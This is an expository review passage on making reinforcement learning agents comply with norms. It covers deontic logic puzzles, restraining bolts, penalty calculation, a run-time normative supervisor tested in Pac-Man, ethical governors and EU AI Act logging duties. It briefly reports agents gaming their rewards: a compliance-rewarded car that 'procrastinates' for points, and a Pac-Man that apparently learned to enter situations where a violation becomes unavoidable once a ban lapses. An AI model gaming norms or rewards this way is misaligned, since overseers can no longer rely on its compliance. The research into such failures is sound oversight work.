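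An agent that has to keep track of past events has more to learn. Abel and colleagues restricted their study to Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that an agent may be unable to learn from them. An automaton keeps only the part of the history needed to apply a norm, but the agent still has to learn a value for every combination of automaton states. Ten norms with three automaton states each could multiply the number of states by 59,049, although many combinations may never occur.

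Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an agent's objective, including reward machines, which use an automaton to determine which rewards apply, and linear temporal logic. Each of these two can express a task that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues argue that no method is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

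Memory does not help with norms that require random choice. If a customs robot must choose passengers for inspection at random, the expected reward of its random policy is an average over the fixed choices it might make, so at least one fixed choice does as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* makes the same point about rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward function can make playing each move with equal probability the only best policy.

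### Moral theories as maximisation

Philosophers have similarly debated whether every moral theory is a form of consequentialism, which ranks outcomes and requires people to bring about the best one available. James Dreier's *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) and Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) defend versions of the idea that other theories can be restated in this form. The method is to include everything that matters morally under a theory in the description of the outcome, then rank the outcomes so that the permitted acts lead to the best ones. For example, a theory may forbid people to break a promise even to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. Each person's ranking then places outcomes in which that person breaks a promise below outcomes in which others do.

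Campbell Brown (2011) replied in *Consequentialize This* that some theories cannot be treated this way. One of his examples is a theory that allows moral dilemmas, situations in which every option is wrong. A theory that tells people to choose the best option cannot match it, because among a finite number of options at least one is best or tied for best, and is therefore permissible.

Even where the translation works, someone has to know which acts the theory permits before they can construct the ranking. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the same circularity in reinforcement learning. If no sum of single-step rewards captures an obligation, the designer has to assign values to whole histories. To choose those values, the designer needs a logical statement of the obligation they were supposed to encode.

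Arnold and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong if it means that no reward function could produce lawful behaviour. With enough memory in the state, a reward function can distinguish compliance from violation for many norms that Markov rewards cannot express. But the designer must first work out which behaviour complies, and this is hardest when norms have exceptions, conflict with each other or apply only after a violation.

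### Strong permissions as refunds

The non-compliance function assigns no penalty to an act that a strong permission covers. A designer can instead keep the penalty and offset it with an equal reward whenever the permission applies.

Neufeld and colleagues (2025) tried such a refund in the merchant game. The merchant loses 88.1 points if it breaks a ban on cutting up trees. After 15 steps, a permission takes effect that returns those points if the merchant is carrying no wood when it cuts up a tree. The trained merchant left the first tree alone, cut up the second once the permission was in effect, and obeyed the ban after that.

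The refund has to match the penalty exactly, because a smaller refund would leave the merchant losing points for a lawful act and a larger one would reward cutting up the tree. Overlapping permissions would also make the total refund too large. If a second permission, with its own refund, let the merchant cut up dead trees, a merchant with no wood who cut up a dead tree would lose 88.1 points and get back 176.2. A logic program avoids this problem because lifting a prohibition twice has the same effect as lifting it once.

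### Conflicts and deadlock

Neufeld's thesis opens with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), in which a robot called Speedy goes to fetch selenium on Mercury. Speedy must obey orders and, under a lower-ranked law, protect itself. Its orders were too casual, which weakens the duty to obey, and it was expensive to build, which strengthens the duty to protect itself. The two duties balance, so Speedy circles the selenium endlessly. Under a fixed ranking, Speedy would have collected the selenium, but in the story the strength of each law also depends on the circumstances.

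Conflicting obligations cause more trouble in standard deontic logic, which treats obligations much like ordinary true statements. If p and not-p are both obligatory, the logic implies that everything else is too, which is called normative explosion. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this by applying the stronger rule, or by deriving neither obligation if the rules are equally strong.

Penalties avoid the explosion too, because an agent that can't obey two norms can still compare what it loses by breaking each. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz (2018) wrote norms in linear temporal logic and gave each one a weight, so that an agent could look for the policy with the smallest weighted violations. They demonstrated the method in a simulated vacuum-cleaning task. Neufeld and colleagues say it resolves conflicts but point out that the paper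 does not mention permissions or duties that follow a violation.

Defeasible logic and ordinary penalties treat an overridden norm differently. When a police officer waves a car through a red light, the driver has done nothing wrong, and in defeasible logic there is no violation. But a person who breaks a promise to meet a friend because a child needs a doctor may still owe the friend an apology, so it makes more sense to say that the person broke a norm for a good reason. Ordinary penalties fit this case better, because the agent still loses points for breaking the norm.

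Whether a norm is violated or switched off can affect what the agent does next. In one of Neufeld and colleagues' tests, a merchant must reach the market before sunset and stay out of dangerous areas, but the only way to the market leads through one. Going breaks one norm and staying breaks the other, a situation called a normative deadlock. Under the danger norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. When Neufeld and colleagues ranked the market norm first, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area but avoided a second one, even though the route through the second offered more resources. If the market norm had switched off the danger norm, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

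Brown's point about dilemmas applies here as well. An agent that maximises a single total always has a best action, and its choice does not show whether that action was lawful or only the least bad. A separate norm objective can show this because compliance scores 0 on it. If every available action gets an immediate penalty, the agent is in a deadlock.

### Duties that follow a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when somebody has broken another norm. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account of the 2025 work by its authors, gives an example from driving. Drivers should keep 10 metres between their car and the cars in front and behind. If the car behind breaks this rule by coming closer, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

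Roderick Chisholm showed in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) that such duties are hard to formalise. His example has four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. But the usual ways of writing them in standard deontic logic either produce a contradiction or make one statement follow from another.

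James Forrester (1984) gave a shorter puzzle in *Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan*. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. Murdering someone gently implies murdering them, and in standard deontic logic, whatever an obligatory act implies is also obligatory. The logic therefore implies that Smith ought to murder Jones.

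Standard deontic logic treats an obligation as something that is true in every ideal world. No murders occur in those worlds, so the logic cannot guide an agent once a murder is under way. A reward function can give such guidance by ranking imperfect outcomes, for instance with 0 for no murder, −1 for a gentle murder and −2 for a brutal one. Reward functions therefore have an advantage here over a simple logic of obligation, provided that they distinguish one violation from two.

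### The pacifist merchant

In a version of the merchant game with a "pacifist" merchant, bandits attack the merchant in dangerous areas. It can fight them off, negotiate by giving up its goods, or try to escape, which always fails in the published tests. Under the game's two norms, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and must negotiate if attacked in one.

Suppose the merchant is already under attack and is carrying goods worth 30 points. Being in this situation breaks the first norm, whatever the merchant does next. Fighting also breaks the second. The table compares a flat penalty of 50 for any action that breaks at least one norm with a penalty of 50 for each norm broken.

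| | Norms broken | Total with a flat penalty | Total with a penalty per norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight and keep the goods | 2 | 30 − 50 = −20 | 30 − 100 = −70 |
| Negotiate and lose the goods | 1 | −50 | −50 |

With the flat penalty, the merchant fights. Raising the penalty doesn't change this, because it lowers the totals for both actions by the same amount. Ranking the norm objective above the task doesn't change it either, because the two actions tie on the norm objective and the merchant then chooses based on the value of the goods.

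Neufeld's fix, violation counting, penalises an action according to how many norms it breaks. Fighting now loses 50 points more than negotiating, which outweighs the 30 points for the goods. Neufeld's theorem about penalty size still holds for the norm objective alone, but when the merchant also earns points for its goods, the penalty must exceed 30 points.

Counting treats every violation as equally serious. If a delivery robot has to choose between crossing two red lights and hitting one person, hitting the person breaks fewer norms. Larger penalties for more serious violations would prevent this, but the designer would again have to choose their sizes. The count also depends on how the rules are worded. A manoeuvre that endangers a cyclist and a pedestrian breaks two norms if there is a separate rule for each, but only one if a single rule covers all road users.

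### Why a temporal formula loses the second duty

A designer could try to write the merchant's norms as one formula in linear temporal logic, where G means "always":

G(¬danger) ∧ G((danger ∧ attacked) → negotiate)

If the merchant is never in danger, it is never attacked in a dangerous area, so the second half of the formula is true whenever the first half is. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to G(¬danger) and does not express the duty to negotiate.

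Once the merchant enters a dangerous area, the formula is false, and no later action can make it true. An agent trained to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula then has no reason to prefer negotiating to fighting, just as it had none under the flat penalty.

Guido Governatori's *Thou Shalt Is Not You Will* (2015) criticised the use of temporal logic for legal norms. Neufeld and colleagues cite it and their own earlier work to support the conclusion that no formula of linear temporal logic faithfully represents an obligation. A formula describes what happens, whereas an obligation describes what ought to happen and can remain in force after somebody breaks it.

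Temporal logic can still describe the violation itself. The merchant breaks its second duty if F(danger ∧ attacked ∧ ¬negotiate) is true, where F means "eventually". If each norm has its own formula and penalty, breaking the first norm does not cancel the second.

### Restraining bolts

This idea developed from the restraining bolt. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) named it after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt is a separate component with its own sensors and a list of temporal formulas, each paired with a reward. It converts the formulas into automata, gives the agent each automaton's current state, and adds a formula's reward when the agent satisfies it.

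One of De Giacomo and colleagues' examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt specifies one drink and one snack for each guest, and no alcohol for minors. Only the bolt can recognise guests and remember what they have had. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the best policy for the combined rewards using only the robot's own observations and the automaton states. They left open how large the bolt's rewards should be.

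Rewarding an agent for compliance can encourage it to delay when norms are conditional. For example, the rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing is also logically satisfied when nobody is there. If a car earns 2 points for every second in which the rule is satisfied and loses 1 point per second for delay, it gains a point for every second it puts off arriving on an empty street. AIhub calls this "procrastination" and reports that in some scenarios the agent either procrastinates or ignores the norms, whatever the rewards.

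*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore reverses the method. Its normative restraining bolts describe violations and penalise the agent when one occurs, so the agent earns nothing when a norm does not apply. After detecting a violation, an automaton must be ready to detect the next one, so for most norms it returns to its initial state. For a duty that the agent must maintain until a deadline, it goes back only one step, so the penalties continue for as long as the agent fails to comply.

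### Computing penalties from a ranking

Designers of normative restraining bolts still had to find the penalties by trial and error. The ordered version of 2025 calculates them from a ranking of the norms. It extends the method that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used for the civility game, and finds the smallest penalties under which the policy that fits the ranking is the best overall.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that if every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, there is a policy that minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. They also prove that if the norms conflict, there is a policy that minimises violations of the highest-ranked norm, then violations of the second among the policies that remain, and so on. Any policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties minimises violations in this order.

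They tested the method in the merchant game:

| Norms | Calculated penalties | What the merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked first); avoid danger | 15.5; 57.5 | Crossed one dangerous area and avoided the second |
| Avoid danger; negotiate if attacked | 2.9; 67.7 | Negotiated in the first area, which it could not avoid, and stayed out of the second |

These penalties do not show which norm is more important. In the first test, the norm ranked first has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant's earnings at the market already give it a reason to go there. In the second test, failing to negotiate has a penalty 23 times as large as entering a dangerous area, although the ranking made no difference in that test. The merchant loses its goods when it negotiates, so only a large penalty for failing to negotiate makes negotiation worthwhile. An auditor who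 saw only the penalties could easily get the priorities backwards, so the designer has to keep the written ranking.

Treating each norm as a separate objective also makes the norms easier to change. The agent has a Q-value for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm without training from scratch, though the program may have to repeat the last step of the penalty calculation. The full calculation for the first test, with two norms on a small map, took about two and a half hours and needed a computer with up to 256 GB of memory.

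### Searching for penalties in a larger game

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) adapts the bolts to neural networks, for which this calculation is impractical. It also moves away from strict ranking, under which a self-driving car that put avoiding collisions first would never leave the garage.

Their program instead tries many combinations of penalties, trains agents with each and scores the results. The score adds the agent's performance in the game to its compliance with each norm. Each norm counts b times as much as the one ranked just below it, and they set b to 10. A small increase in violations of an important norm is therefore acceptable if it prevents many violations of a lesser one.

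They tested this in a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and 55 food pellets. One norm forbids eating ghosts. A second, ranked higher, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, so it complies best by eating exactly one. A third is a contrary-to-duty obligation to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. The table gives violations per game for two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN.

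| Norms and algorithm | Failed to eat a ghost in time | Ghosts eaten | Failed to stop afterwards | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms, PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| First two norms, PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | – | 82% |
| First two norms, DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | – | 18% |
| All three norms, PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

PPO came close to the ideal of one ghost per game and almost always stopped afterwards. With the same penalties for the two conflicting norms, DQN mostly avoided the ghosts, often broke the higher-ranked norm and lost most of its games. The penalties therefore encode the intended priority only if the learning method can find the right policy. Training on images of the game failed for every set of conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between passing up a ghost and receiving the penalty at 100 points.

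The designer also has to choose b, which means judging how many violations of one norm are as bad as one violation of another. In a test where Pac-Man had to eat a ghost early but was allowed to eat only the blue one, a higher b slightly improved compliance with the first norm but led to many more violations of the second. A value of b is still easier to discuss than a list of penalties.

### Constraining the policy

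Makarova and Abbas separate the norm from the reward function. The reward covers only the agent's mission, and the norm is a logical formula about probabilities, such as "with a probability of at least 85%, reach the goal without entering the hazard on the way". Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and works through the states one at a time. In each state, it considers only actions that keep the probability high enough and changes the policy if one of them increases the mission reward. It stops when no single allowed change increases the reward.

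They prove that every policy along the way satisfies the formula and that no permitted change to a single action would improve the final one. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would take several changes at once. The algorithm found the best policy in a four-state test problem but stopped at a worse one in a six-state problem about a robot on a grid. Occasional random changes helped, but with the example formula above, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs even at the best setting.

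No reward can make this agent break the norm, so the designer does not need to set a penalty. But the algorithm needs the probability of each next state and a compliant policy to start from. In a deadlock, no such policy exists. Makarova and Abbas say they do not yet address conflicts between norms.

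## Checking each action against written norms at run time

A designer can also leave the trained policy unchanged and check each action just before the agent takes it, which is called run-time compliance checking. This needs no penalty, because the agent cannot choose a forbidden action while a lawful one is available. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes such a checker for an agent that plays Pac-Man. The supervisor is built around SPINdle, the theorem prover also used for the non-compliance function.

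### The procedure

The supervisor sits between the part of the agent that works out the current state and the policy that chooses an action. Before every move it goes through five steps:

1. It receives the state and the list of possible actions. In Pac-Man, these are the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and which moves the walls allow.
2. It translates the state into facts and the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic.
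3. It runs SPINdle on the facts and rules.
4. It removes every action that SPINdle has proved to be forbidden.
5. It passes the remaining actions to the policy, which picks the one with the highest Q-value.

In the second step, the supervisor generates only the definitions that apply in the current state, so SPINdle rarely had to process more than 50 rules. A complete set of definitions for the large maze, which has 220 cells, would cover every pair of positions from which Pac-Man could reach a ghost.

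Pac-Man cannot tell where a ghost will go next, so any move that could end with Pac-Man eating a ghost is defined as eating it. Moving north is forbidden if a scared ghost is in the cell to the north or next to that cell, and standing still is forbidden if a scared ghost is one step away.

With the ban on eating ghosts in force, the agent trained only on score ate 0.043 ghosts per game instead of 1.74 and won about as often as before. Its average score fell by about 400 points, which made it almost the same as the score of the agent that had learned to avoid all ghosts.

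### When every move is forbidden

The 0.043 ghosts per game come mainly from states in which no move complies. Neufeld and colleagues describe one from their test games. A scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man, and another is around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man can go west, go east or stop. Going east takes him into the first ghost's cell, and going west takes him to a cell that the second ghost can also enter. If he stops, the first ghost may run into him. SPINdle therefore proves all three moves forbidden, and the fourth step leaves the policy no moves to choose from.

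The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. It takes the moves one at a time, adds the assumption that the move is obligatory, and runs SPINdle again. In this logic a fact beats a defeasible rule, so every rule against the move now loses. SPINdle logs which rules applied, which lost and which were irrelevant because their conditions did not hold. The supervisor uses this log to give the move a score:

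score = rules applied − rules defeated

It passes the highest-scoring move to the agent, or all the top moves if several tie. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. Kumārila, a seventh-century author of the school, discussed how to resolve conflicts between Vedic commands, and under its principle of economy the school prefers the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

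Under the ban alone, the three moves tie, so the policy may pick any of them. Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation, modelled on Forrester's gentle murder, that Pac-Man must stand still if it does eat a ghost. The table counts only these two norms because the rules that link moves to eating affect all three moves equally.

| Move | Ban on eating ghosts | "Stand still" norm | Score under the ban alone | Score under both norms |
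|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Defeated | Defeated | −1 | −2 |
| East | Defeated | Defeated | −1 | −2 |
| Stop | Defeated | Applied | −1 | 0 |

With the second norm in force, the supervisor returns only Stop, which it still classifies as a violation because Pac-Man might eat a ghost.

The score can favor a move that violates more norms, although this example does not show it. A move that satisfies three norms and breaks two scores 1, so the supervisor prefers it to a move that satisfies one and breaks one, which scores 0. Neufeld could not prove that the score picks the move with the fewest violations for every set of norms, and later designed a second version of the supervisor that does. This version adds each move as a fact, looks for anything that is obligatory but not true, and counts only those failures.

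The second version also handles obligations that the agent can meet in more than one way. Suppose a car must give way, and either stopping or slowing down would count. The first version works with obligations and prohibitions of single moves, so it would need one obligation to stop and another to slow down. Each obligation would forbid the other move, because the car can take only one action at a time. The second version instead checks whether each move would meet the obligation to give way. Stopping and slowing down both would, so it removes only driving on.

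Neufeld used this version for the pacifist merchant, whose policy had learned nothing about the norms. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area because it had no other route, gave up its goods when bandits attacked, and took the safe path around the second area. The second version is slower because it runs the prover once for every possible move at every step, whereas the first usually runs it once per step.

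### What a violation record shows

Whenever no lawful move is left, the supervisor saves a timestamped file containing the state, the possible moves and the answer it gave. An engineer can submit the same state again and see the facts, the norms in force and how each prohibition was derived, if somebody has kept the version of the norms that applied at the time.

For the delivery robot that crossed on red, a log of rewards contained only the number −40. A supervisor's record would show whether the facts included a police officer's signal, which rule forbade crossing, and whether a permission had lifted that prohibition. This is enough to answer Neufeld's three questions: whether the decision complied, under which norms, and by what reasoning. The record would not explain why the policy selected one lawful move over another, because that choice still depends on Q-values.

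In Pac-Man, the records helped explain the violations. Over 2,000 games, half with each of two trained policies, almost every violation happened because Pac-Man was in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost closing in from each side. The only exception was a dead end with a ghost at its one exit. Neufeld and colleagues then proved that no other kind of trap exists under this norm. Pac-Man always has an unblocked exit at a junction of three or more paths, because there are only two ghosts. The violations therefore came from the layout of the maze, and no correction to the rules about eating would have prevented them.

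A record of the final state doesn't show how Pac-Man reached it. Pac-Man may have eaten a power pellet a few moves earlier with a ghost at either end of the corridor, and each of those moves was lawful. Someone investigating a road accident would also want to see the earlier decisions. The supervisor can log its conclusions at every step, so keeping this history only requires enough storage.

A missing record can be informative too. In an early test of 100 games, Pac-Man was allowed to eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. He ate one blue ghost, but the supervisor recorded no violation. It must therefore have judged the move lawful, which led Neufeld and colleagues to the gap described earlier, in which a ghost becomes scared only as Pac-Man runs into it. They could find the gap only because the game counts eaten ghosts independently of the supervisor. A company that relied on its supervisor's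 records alone would miss such a violation.

### Adding and changing norms

The norms are outside the policy, so a designer can edit them without retraining the agent. After Pac-Man ate a blue ghost, Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against entering "danger" and defined certain places in the maze as dangerous when a ghost is near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, but it won 87, down from 94.

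The drop in wins was probably due to chance. Neufeld and colleagues repeated both tests over 1,000 games with an agent that had trained on 250 games instead of 100. It won 90.1% of games with the extra norm and 89.3% without it, and ate no blue ghosts either way. The better player apparently had no reason to enter the dead end, which contains no food. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that norms are worth testing on a weak agent first, because it gets into situations that a strong one avoids.

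A designer can also change which violation the agent commits when it can't avoid one. Neufeld added a second ban that covers only the blue ghost, so that eating it breaks two norms and eating the orange one breaks one. In 1,000 games, a trapped Pac-Man ate 34 orange ghosts and two blue ones, both in dead ends where it had no orange ghost to choose instead.

Other changes had large side effects. The results below come from 1,000 games each in the large maze.

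| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Do not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 |
| Cautious: do not eat ghosts or enter a power pellet's cell | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Over-cautious: do not eat ghosts or enter the area around a power pellet | 0% | −175 | 0 |
| Do not eat ghosts, but the ban ends after one violation | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.097 |
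| Do not eat ghosts, but the ban ends for a colour once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost of that colour | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.068 |

Pac-Man's win rate fell from about 91% to 13.9% under the cautious norms. The norms look sensible because Pac-Man needs power pellets to eat ghosts but not to win.

Part of the explanation is that a forbidden cell works like a wall. It creates new dead ends in the maze, and when ordinary ghosts trap Pac-Man in one, the supervisor blocks its escape over the pellet. The other part is that the policy was never trained to go around the pellet. Suppose the Q-values are 120 for moving north onto the pellet, 90 for stopping and 85 for going south. The supervisor removes the move north, so Pac-Man stops. The state is nearly the same on the next turn, so Pac-Man stops again, and it may keep stopping until a ghost arrives.

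The over-cautious norms forbid Pac-Man from entering areas of three by four cells. These areas also contain ordinary food, so Pac-Man cannot win without breaking a norm, and the supervisor kept it out in every game. The agent ate no ghosts under either set of norms. A designer who looked only at the number of ghosts eaten would rate these two sets as the best in the table, so the agent's success at its task belongs in the same report.

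Even a well-drawn norm can hurt an agent's performance if the agent has little room to move. In the small maze, the plain ban on eating ghosts cut the win rate from 68.5% to 46.6% and the average score from 442 to 25. Neufeld suggests that the small maze has few safe places, so losing a move is more likely to be fatal.

### A ban that ends after the first violation

The last two rows of the table report tests of permissions that come into force when Pac-Man breaks the ban. To keep track of the violation, the supervisor adds the fact "violated" to the state for the rest of the game. A strong permission then cancels the ban.

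When the permission covered both ghosts, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the plain ban. Only 55 of the 97 were violations, because a violation ended the ban and made the other 42 lawful. When the permission covered only ghosts of the colour Pac-Man had already eaten, it ate 68 ghosts and committed 57 violations. The first permission therefore more than doubled the number of ghosts eaten, while the number of violations rose much less. A violation count is a poor measure of harm when one violation makes it lawful to eat more ghosts.

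Neufeld and colleagues explain the increase in violations by suggesting that Pac-Man earned more points from ghosts once the ban had ended, and learned to get into situations where eating one was unavoidable. They propose withholding the reward for any outcome that results from a violation. Their explanation implies that the agent was learning while the supervisor was active. It is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because a difference of 12 or 14 violations in 1,000 games could easily be luck. The 42 extra ghosts follow from the permission itself, whether or not this explanation is correct.

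### Running times

On an ordinary laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97 milliseconds, to reach its conclusions in the games with the ban on eating ghosts. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.5 centimetres in 1.1 milliseconds and 1.3 metres in 97 milliseconds.

These times apply to about 50 rules. Because the time grows in proportion to the rule set, 5,000 rules would take roughly 110 milliseconds on average. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot at walking pace, but it limits a car to about nine decisions a second, even before counting the policy's own computing time. Generating only the relevant rules greatly reduces the checking time, because a traffic code may contain thousands of provisions but few apply at any one junction.

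The lesser-evil step took much longer, 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. Pac-Man usually has three possible moves when trapped between two ghosts, so scoring each move takes about 15 milliseconds. A car with 20 steering angles and 10 levels of braking or acceleration has 200 possible actions. Scoring them all at that rate would take three seconds, during which the car travels about 40 metres. The supervisor runs this step only when no lawful action is left, which on the road is likely to be an emergency. A designer would have to shortlist a few actions in advance or prepare the answers for typical emergencies.

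Neufeld and colleagues call the extra computation substantial but not prohibitive. They accept that their design puts transparency and oversight ahead of speed, and expect it to work best where users have the same priorities.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The use of a separate module to veto actions predates the supervisor. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan proposed a module for autonomous weapons that checks a planned use of force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a logical form, which may come from deontic logic. Shim and Arkin later adapted the governor to healthcare, where it monitored conversations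 between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

When Arkin's governor intervenes, it must notify both the human operator and the system's planner, so that the planner can replan. The normative supervisor doesn't notify the policy. It only removes actions from the list, and the policy takes the best one left. This is why Pac-Man got stuck beside the power pellets. A planner notified that the cell was closed could have looked for another route, but a policy that uses a fixed table or formula for Q-values cannot.

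*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that a governor has to classify the situation correctly before it can apply its rules. In wars where fighters don't wear uniforms, even people find it very hard to tell soldiers from civilians. The objection applies equally to the supervisor, which also has to classify situations correctly. The Pac-Man tests provide little evidence of whether it can do this, because the game supplies the exact position and condition of every ghost.

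Later governors gather more information before they decide. In the Jiminy design, which Alcaraz builds on, the program combines the arguments of several interested parties to work out which actions an agent may take. Alan Winfield and colleagues developed a "consequence engine", which simulates each action and filters the actions by their results. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) states properties that such a robot should have in a form that a program can check. One is that the robot may choose an action that makes it fall into a hole only if every alternative is at least as bad in a specified way, such as a person falling in instead.

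Simulation would help with Pac-Man's traps, since the supervisor considers only the next move. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) argues that even governors that look some way ahead judge only single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far an agent's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. This total could identify the delivery robot whose small risks add up to one injury a day, but somebody would still have to decide what total is too high.

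### Shields and glass boxes

A shield also blocks actions, but a program computes it before the agent starts acting. The designer writes a safety condition in linear temporal logic, and the program uses a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a breach. Neufeld explains that a shield therefore needs knowledge of how the environment behaves, whereas the supervisor needs only the current observations and basic facts about how the game works.

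In return, a shield can look further ahead. With a good model of how ghosts move, it could keep Pac-Man out of corridors where two ghosts might close in. The supervisor can do this only if someone writes a norm about those corridors. But if the rules change, the shield must be recomputed, while the supervisor applies a new norm from the next move. Temporal logic also handles duties that follow a violation poorly, and a shield shares this weakness.

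Neither design suits an agent whose owner won't let outsiders connect anything to its decision process. For such cases, Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019). People translate a value such as fairness into norms, and the norms into requirements that a program can test on the system's inputs and outputs. Monitors then check these requirements while the system runs, without looking inside it, so the system can remain a black box.

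The translation from value to norm to requirement resembles the chain of constitutive norms from "benevolent" to "do not move north", and it produces a similar written record. The main difference is that a glass box is designed to detect breaches, while the supervisor is designed to prevent them. Neufeld and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had implemented or tested the glass-box proposal, so there are no results to compare with theirs.

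### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some AI systems to keep logs. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page says that high-risk AI systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The second paragraph, which Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives in full, requires the logs to cover events relevant to three purposes:

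- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it is on the market
- letting the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system on the market before the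 relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The same amendment took machinery, which includes many robots, out of the full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements, including those on logs, to the annexes of the separate regulation on machinery. A company that builds delivery robots will therefore probably find its logging duties there.

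The first two paragraphs of Article 12 require a record of events and do not mention norms or reasoning. A log entry that the robot crossed on red at 14:05 might well be sufficient, even if nobody could tell from it whether the robot was allowed to cross. A supervisor's records also include the grounds for each verdict, but in the Pac-Man tests the supervisor saved a file only when it found no lawful move. That would miss a collision caused by a wrong sensor reading, since the supervisor would have classified the move as lawful. To use such records for Article 12, a company would need to log ordinary decisions too, along with the version of the norms in force, because editing the norms changes how the robot behaves.

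## What training, run-time checking and both together achieve

A theorem prover can help an agent follow norms by deciding when to punish the agent during training, which Neufeld calls norm-guided reinforcement learning, or by removing forbidden moves while the agent operates. Neufeld tested each method alone and then both together on the "benevolent" Pac-Man, whose norms amount to a ban on eating ghosts.

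### Results in the small maze

| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided training | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Run-time checking alone | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Run-time checking alone stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts, but he lost more than half his games. Norm-guided training cut the number of ghosts he ate by five-sixths and raised the win rate. With both methods, Pac-Man won most often and ate one ghost in 1,000 games.

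Training hardly changed the average score because two effects cancelled out. A win earns 500 points and a loss deducts 500, so winning an additional 13.5% of games adds about 135 points per game. Each ghost is worth 200 points, so eating 0.709 fewer per game loses about 142. The agent trained on score alone seems to have risked more defeats to eat more ghosts.

Most of the 142 ghosts the norm-guided agent ate were avoidable. When the supervisor checked the same policy's moves, all but one of these violations disappeared and the win rate went up. A larger penalty would probably not have helped, since strict ranking, which ignores the size of the penalty, produced exactly the same results as a weighted sum. A more likely cause is that the agent had too little experience of some states. Its norm values start at 0, which is also the value of perfect compliance, so the agent treats a forbidden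 move it never tried in training as lawful.

### Why checking alone plays badly

A Q-learning agent plans during training, when later rewards raise or lower the values of earlier actions. Afterwards it only looks these values up. If the supervisor then removes moves that those values depend on, the values are no longer accurate for the game the agent is playing.

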